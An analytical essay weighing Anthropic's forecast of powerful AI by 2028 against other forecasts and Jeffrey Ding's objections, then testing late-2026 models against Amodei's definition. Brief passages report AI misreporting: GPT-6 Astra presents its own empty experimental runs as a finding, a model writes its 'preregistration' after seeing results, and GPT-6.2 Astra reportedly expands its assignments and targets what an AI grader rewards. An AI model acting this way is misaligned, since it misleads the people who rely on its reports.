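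All the group's forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather use these AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. This AI would be better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks and could automate all white-collar work. This is the milestone here closest to Amodei's definition. It is broader, because he says "most" fields rather than virtually all tasks, but it doesn't require millions of copies, as his does.

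Lifland and colleagues extrapolated recent trends in several ways to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, and most of the methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence because most of the methods share sources, starting from Anthropic's own records or from METR's study of them. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps, or if METR's estimate of the acceleration is wrong, several of the dates will be wrong.

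Lifland and colleagues' full model gives a median of February 2027, but they had to adjust it. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. They looked for why the model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When something happens that a model gave such a low probability, that is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model less.

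In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi finds the new forecasts somewhat too aggressive. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. thezvi also complains that many people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months.

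An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, much later than Anthropic's forecast of 2028. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

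| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Month of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 50% | April 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050 | 50% | April to May 2026 |
| Clark | AI can build its successor without people | End of 2027 | 30% | May 2026 |
| Clark | AI can build its successor without people | End of 2028 | Over 60% | May 2026 |
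| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | 50% | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including a two-hour Turing test | November 2030 | 50% | July 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | 50% | August 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% | November 2026 |
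| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | November 2026 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its forecasters want companies and governments to slow it down, so if people take the warning seriously, the dates could pass without showing whether the forecast was good. The real-world chance of these events must also be lower than the table suggests, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is.

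### Who has been right so far?

The expert panel's date is more than 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's, and different definitions can't explain the gap. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would also meet the panel's standard, unless it was very expensive to run, so the panel's milestone should come earlier. The panel answered before 12 May, months before METR's report, which explains some of the gap. Most of it must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and one side is badly wrong.

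Faster forecasts have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they expected something in six months, it was best to assume it would take between six and 18 months.

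If company leaders are typically up to a year early however far ahead they look, Anthropic's "2028" means some time between 2028 and the end of 2029. If their errors grow with distance, the wait could be up to three times as long as they say. The end of 2028 is about 31 months after the paper's publication, and three times that would lead to early 2034. Eighteen months of results can't show which is right, but they make it hard to accept the panel's date of 2050 without a good reason to think that its superforecasters have since corrected the mistake.

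Forecasters can build a record like this only if they define what they are predicting. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. The report's editors grade their predictions each year, and they counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. They will have trouble grading this one, and anyone grading Anthropic's forecast will have the same trouble.

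### Ding's case against the date

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who called the date an unfounded assumption, objects that it keeps moving. Amodei's earlier date of 2026 or 2027 and Anthropic's date of 2028 were both about two years away when they were published, counting to the middle of each forecast period.

Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him ever since that AGI was two years away. In ChinAI, he compares AGI to a basketball player whom a commentator called "always two years away from being two years away". He looks forward to next year's paper, in which he expects Anthropic to say the window closes in 2030.

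The complaint is fair because Anthropic doesn't explain its dates, and Anthropic could answer it by saying what changed. But it doesn't show that the latest date is wrong. "To have arrived" by 2028 also allows for 2027, so the date may have moved less than it seems. In 2026, by contrast, Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project both moved their forecasts to earlier dates, as you would expect if AGI was getting closer.

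Ding's objection to the speed of the effects is stronger, because he has studied how technologies spread. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he looked at more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than through spectacular weapons. He therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military AI capability in "weeks, not years". Anthropic bases the claim on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

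Ding's best example is a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. They also had to switch from programming to designing the environment in which AI agents worked and checking what the agents did. Ding argues that if three specialists at OpenAI had to make these adjustments, a whole economy or army will need much longer to adapt.

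Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while companies, professions and laws still change slowly, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

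Amodei accepts much of this. He separates the date when powerful AI exists from the date when it changes society, and in June 2026 he worried about the gap. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, which Amodei warns AI will "jam or overload" unless governments reform it. At that pace, a drug that AI designed at the end of 2028 would reach patients in about 2036. So slow diffusion is a good objection to Anthropic's scenario of unprecedented growth in 2028, but not to the forecast itself, if it is about capability.

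Slow diffusion delays AI capability only if it also slows AI research, and it should slow research much less than it slows the wider economy. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training, without a regulator's permission or new customers. OpenAI's engineers did have to reorganise their work, which is evidence that even AI companies have some difficulty adapting. But three people can reorganise far faster than an economy, and better models may stop producing poor code.

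In a comment under the post, a reader who admires Ding's book makes a similar complaint, saying that apart from one sentence, he dismisses the possibility of AI improving itself. That is slightly unfair, since Ding raises the possibility and offers the OpenAI example in reply. But that example is about how hard it is to work with current models, so it doesn't address how good later ones will become. Electricity did not invent better generators, so its history doesn't cover this case either.

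### Does Anthropic need a short deadline?

Ding suspects that the short deadline serves Anthropic's policy aims. The company argues that "we have only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition with China, and he sees this as using an emergency for its own purposes. Ding, a former evangelical Christian, compares the company to believers who justify wars by claiming that the end times are near.

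The date affects the argument for limiting chip sales to China. The limits may push China to build its own chip industry and supply chains that future limits can't affect. That drawback would come too late to matter much if AI changes the balance of power in two years. If the change takes ten years or more, as Ding thinks likely, the drawback matters much more and the benefits of the limits matter less.

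Amodei had already denied that his view depends on the date. In footnote 35 of the January 2026 essay, he writes that America shouldn't sell chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away. He argues that China will develop its own chips whatever America does, though this will take many years, so selling it American chips wouldn't make it dependent and would only give it a big boost in the meantime.

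But Amodei weakens the point in footnote 46 of the same essay, where he says that withholding chips can delay authoritarian states by no more than a few years, because after that they will have built their own. The delay could decide who has powerful AI first if it arrives within those few years, but a delay that ended in the early 2030s may not matter if powerful AI arrives in 2045. Amodei can consistently support the limits on either timeline, but he has much more reason to on the short one. A law would also be less urgent if powerful AI were decades away, since Congress could take its usual several years to pass it.

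None of this makes the forecast insincere, but it does make Anthropic's confidence weak evidence by itself. A company that honestly expected powerful AI by 2028 would want quick action, and would write much the same paper as one that picked the date to get quick action. The AI Futures Project has given even earlier dates, and it wants frontier companies, including Anthropic, to pause or slow down. Anthropic's commercial interests alone therefore can't easily explain short timelines, though an early date also makes the case for a pause more urgent. The superforecasters have no common policy to promote, but as a group they have underestimated recent progress the most.

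## The definition checked against the AI systems of late 2026

Another way to judge Anthropic's date is to see how much of Amodei's definition AI already satisfies. Three companies released new flagship models in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and several versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic also offers approved organisations Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards.

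The verdicts below count an achievement by any AI system. This is generous, because Amodei's definition requires one model, or several working together, to have all six properties. But the verdicts may also understate what AI can do, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

### Intelligence

AI most clearly meets the standard in mathematics. Amodei's example is proving unsolved theorems. The Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

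On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day they translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and mathematicians had proved its three-dimensional case only the year before.

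The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is far more famous. It states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely connected to the spacing of the prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalised version. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Specialists confirmed it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the specialists compiled every file, made sure that the statement matched Riemann's, and looked for unproven assumptions. Several checking programs written in different ways also accepted the proof, so it is unlikely that a fault in one of them let an error through.

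Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. He suggested directions, and Claude developed the arguments and did more and more of the work. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He still doesn't understand all of the proof.

On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The number of arithmetic steps it needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

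The best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve these three problems, so it is hard to argue that AI is still below the level of a Nobel Prize winner in mathematics. AI is also making progress in theoretical physics, where Fable 5.2 solved two open problems, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The results in biology are useful but less impressive. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design new proteins, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of the 322 proteins, or about 11%, attached to their targets in laboratory tests. A protein that attaches to its target would still need much more work to become a medicine. The percentage is also hard to interpret by itself because some targets are harder than others. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel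 Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, so researchers could test Amodei's standard unusually directly by giving GPT-6.2 and Baker's laboratory the same targets and comparing the results.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but as of early October nobody knew what it did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.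 Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Even if Claude made the discovery independently, a human team had already made much the same one, so it doesn't show that Claude is better than the best biologists.

Amodei's software example is writing a difficult codebase from scratch. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage, windows and installer. That seems to match the example. But models are less reliable at modifying existing code. On FrontierCode, which tests this, Fable 5.2 scored 45.6% according to Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* and 49.1% according to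 24tv.ua's *Anthropic випустила нову модель Claude Fable, яка обійшла GPT-6 Astra*.

Fable 5.2 also designed a voice assistant, a speakerphone and a virtual pet. The circuits in all three worked without electrical changes after manufacture. A good engineer could do the same, so this is evidence of engineering competence but not of genius.

No AI novel seems to have won as much recognition as the mathematical proofs, and the best evidence about writing is indirect. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm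 mattered, the model gave confident readings without checking what Auden had said about the poem. It could fix each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't notice any of them itself, and a novelist has to notice when a chapter is dull.

So AI meets this requirement in some fields but not in "most" of them. Of the five fields Amodei names, AI has reached the required level in mathematics and arguably in programming, but the evidence falls short for biology, engineering and writing.

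### Interfaces and remote work

Models can use most of the interfaces a remote worker uses. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 accepts only text and images and produces only text, so it couldn't join a phone call by itself. This is a minor obstacle, because Amodei allows for several models working together, and a developer could connect Fable 5.2 to a speech model. It can also make videos by writing code, as it did for Mollick after a single instruction.

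The skill requirement is much harder to meet, because AI has to outdo the world's best remote workers. Epoch AI has tested models against a lower standard, that of its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of this test, in which six models did 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

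Epoch AI graded the models by the same criteria it uses for its staff, and a task counted as ready to automate only if a model satisfied all of them. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

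The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a human designer made a clean one.

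Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six reached the employee standard, although two have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI drops tasks that AI has mastered, which makes the models look somewhat worse. For example, it removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But an AI that surpassed the best remote workers in the world would have no trouble with the remaining tasks.

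Scores on professional benchmarks depend heavily on how the work is graded. GPT-6.2 Astra got 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit. On a legal benchmark where a submission has to meet every requirement, it got only 15%, and Fable 5.2 got 7.2%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that a single invented citation is enough for a submission to score zero. Many human lawyers might fail a test this strict, but the leading models also score only 51% to 54% on AutomationBench, which covers business processes.

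The models therefore do not meet the requirement. The interfaces exist, but the models fall short of competent employees, a lower standard than Amodei's, on some ordinary office tasks.

### Working alone for days or weeks

AI can keep working for days. Fable 5.2 spent eight days on its operating system, directing over 1,000 copies of itself that wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock. That is the kind of assignment Amodei describes, and the model finished it.

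Mollick gave Fable 5.2 two less clearly defined projects. For one, he told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, wrote sample issues, and asked permission before sending any requests to officials. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan. The model estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because some of the systems it depended on didn't exist yet, so whether the model can run a business for a year remains unknown.

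He also asked the model to choose an unsolved question about entrepreneurship and write a research paper on it. The model studied how changes in the fee for registering a company affected registrations. It estimated that they rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later business activity didn't change to match, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, and he spent less than an hour on it.

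But the assignment included preregistering the study, which means committing publicly to a method before seeing the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. A smart employee who did that would have missed the point of preregistration. The paper was also 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. These problems resemble the poor judgement that led to two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

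The definition also requires the model to ask for clarification when necessary. Fable 5.2 seems fairly good at understanding what people want, at least in Mollick's tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It also says the model tends to expand its assignments and aim for whatever an AI grader would reward. That is one blogger's judgement, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more to do to make the new models nice to work with.

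AI partly meets this requirement. It can work for a week on software when the criteria for success are clear, but it isn't yet reliable enough to do the same with a vague assignment.

### Robots and laboratory equipment

The definition sets no level of skill for using physical tools, so an AI only has to be able to control them.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. In another simulation, RoboDojo, models control a two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and beat most systems designed specifically for robots. Fable 5.2 also controlled real robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture.

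How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic's researchers found that models mostly fail when they must move each joint themselves, but can find their way around and handle objects when they supervise a controller trained in advance. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models couldn't control a humanoid without such a controller. Needing a controller doesn't disqualify them under Amodei's definition, because the AI is allowed to use existing tools, including this one.

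Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model designed for robots, performed most reliably. It sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A factory would need to deal with the 4% of attempts that fail, but Amodei requires only that the AI can control robots.

The evidence for laboratories is weaker. The protein and capsid results show that AI can design and predict on a computer, but not that it can operate the equipment needed to test its ideas. Unscrewing a bottle cap is a useful laboratory skill, but only a small part of running an experiment. AI would need to do much more to run a laboratory by itself, but the definition says "robots, or laboratory equipment", so the robots are enough to meet the requirement.

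### Number and speed of copies

The companies don't seem to publish how many copies of a model they run at once, so this requirement calls for a rough estimate. The definition refers to the computing resources that trained the model. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, of which training might use 40% in practice. If the run lasted 100 days, it would have needed:

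5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 145,000 chips

Running two million copies on the same hardware would require each chip to serve about 14 at once. Chips normally process many users' requests together, so this is possible for a model of moderate size. It would be harder for a very large model, which needs several chips just to store its parameters. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, so each would have to serve only 1.3 copies, which is much easier. The largest data centers can therefore probably run millions of copies, though perhaps not of the most demanding models.

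Running a million copies of Fable 5.2 nonstop would cost about $41 billion a year, which is high but not absurd. That is roughly half of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, and it excludes the cost of the text the copies read. The estimate uses Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens of output and assumes that each copy writes a page of 650 tokens every 20 seconds, the speed Amodei gave for models in 2024. At that speed, a copy would produce about 2.8 million tokens a day, which would cost $112.

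Writing a page in 20 seconds is 90 times as fast as a person who takes half an hour. But Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers. If it wrote nine pages of reasoning for each page of final text, it would be only nine times as fast as that person, slightly below Amodei's range of 10 to 100. Customers can pay double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster, which would bring the model back into that range.

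Models are slower when they operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be ten times human speed only if the tasks took people almost seven hours. Amodei makes an allowance for slow software, so some of the delay may not count against the model.

Companies use far fewer copies than this for their own work. By August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research teams worked 19 hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. For a researcher with a 40-hour week, that is 760 agent-hours a week, or four to five agents running nonstop. The number of copies in use is limited by how much work people can find for agents and supervise, as well as by the number of chips.

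This requirement is partly met. The number of copies is probably achievable and the speed is sufficient for most written work, but nobody has demonstrated both at that scale with the best models.

### Working together

Copies of a model can easily work independently, so the only doubt is whether they can collaborate. Anthropic used about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours, which led to the disputed enzyme discovery. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years for one person. A database search is easy to divide, though, because each agent can search a different part and report what it finds.

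The operating system is better evidence, because its parts have to fit together. A thousand Fable 5.2 agents also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. They took 30 hours, while an earlier Claude research model had needed 11 days. In this kind of work, a mistake in one part of the proof can hold up every part that depends on it.

It isn't clear how efficient these teams were. If all thousand agents worked on the operating system throughout the eight days, they spent 192,000 agent-hours on it, nearly a century of full-time work for one person. That would be excellent efficiency if a human team needed 100 person-years for the same work, but poor if it needed only ten.

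Mollick's long research paper shows how collaboration can go wrong. He had one set of agents criticise the work of another, as colleagues might. Each round of criticism added material, but good colleagues would also have suggested cutting most of it.

This requirement is also partly met. A thousand copies can collaborate on a large, well-defined project, but a country of geniuses would have at least a million copies, and most of its projects wouldn't be so well defined.

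### The verdicts

| Property | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence above a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Nothing comparable in biology, engineering or fiction | Partly met |
| A remote worker's interfaces, with skill beyond the best people | 89.3% on a test of computer use | No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees | Not met |
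| Autonomous work for days or weeks | An operating system in eight days | Poor judgement on open-ended research | Partly met |
| Control of physical tools | Robots that sort parts and open bottles | Unreliable control, and little evidence from laboratories | Met |
| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Data centers with enough chips, and fast writing | Slow computer use, and no demonstration at that scale | Partly met |
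| Independent or cooperative copies | Teams of 1,000 agents on one project | No evidence of efficient teamwork on a larger scale | Partly met |

AI systems are furthest from meeting the definition's requirement of skill at remote work. AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century, but it still can't reliably make a good chart in Epoch AI's style. Mollick calls this combination "jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. His standard is much lower than Amodei's because it requires the skill of an ordinary expert instead of the world's best.

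Amodei argues that gaps like these may not matter for long. AI companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one on tasks that expose them, so most gaps close quickly. Fable's score on RoboDojo, for example, rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between two versions, and Epoch AI dropped the chart-making task. But gaps can also reopen. If thezvi is right about GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released a more intelligent model that was worse at understanding its users. Gaps in taste may close more slowly, because no program can reliably score taste.

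Amodei's definition allows some unevenness in intelligence, which has to be exceptional only in "most" fields. But the remote work requirement covers "all of these tasks", so gaps in a system's ability to do them count against its meeting the definition, even if they would close within a year.

How much the gaps matter in practice depends on whether software or people have to find the mistakes. The proof checker Lean finds them in mathematics, but people have to find them in office work. If a million copies of an AI system each produced one flawed report a day, and an expert could correct ten a day, correcting them all would take 100,000 experts.
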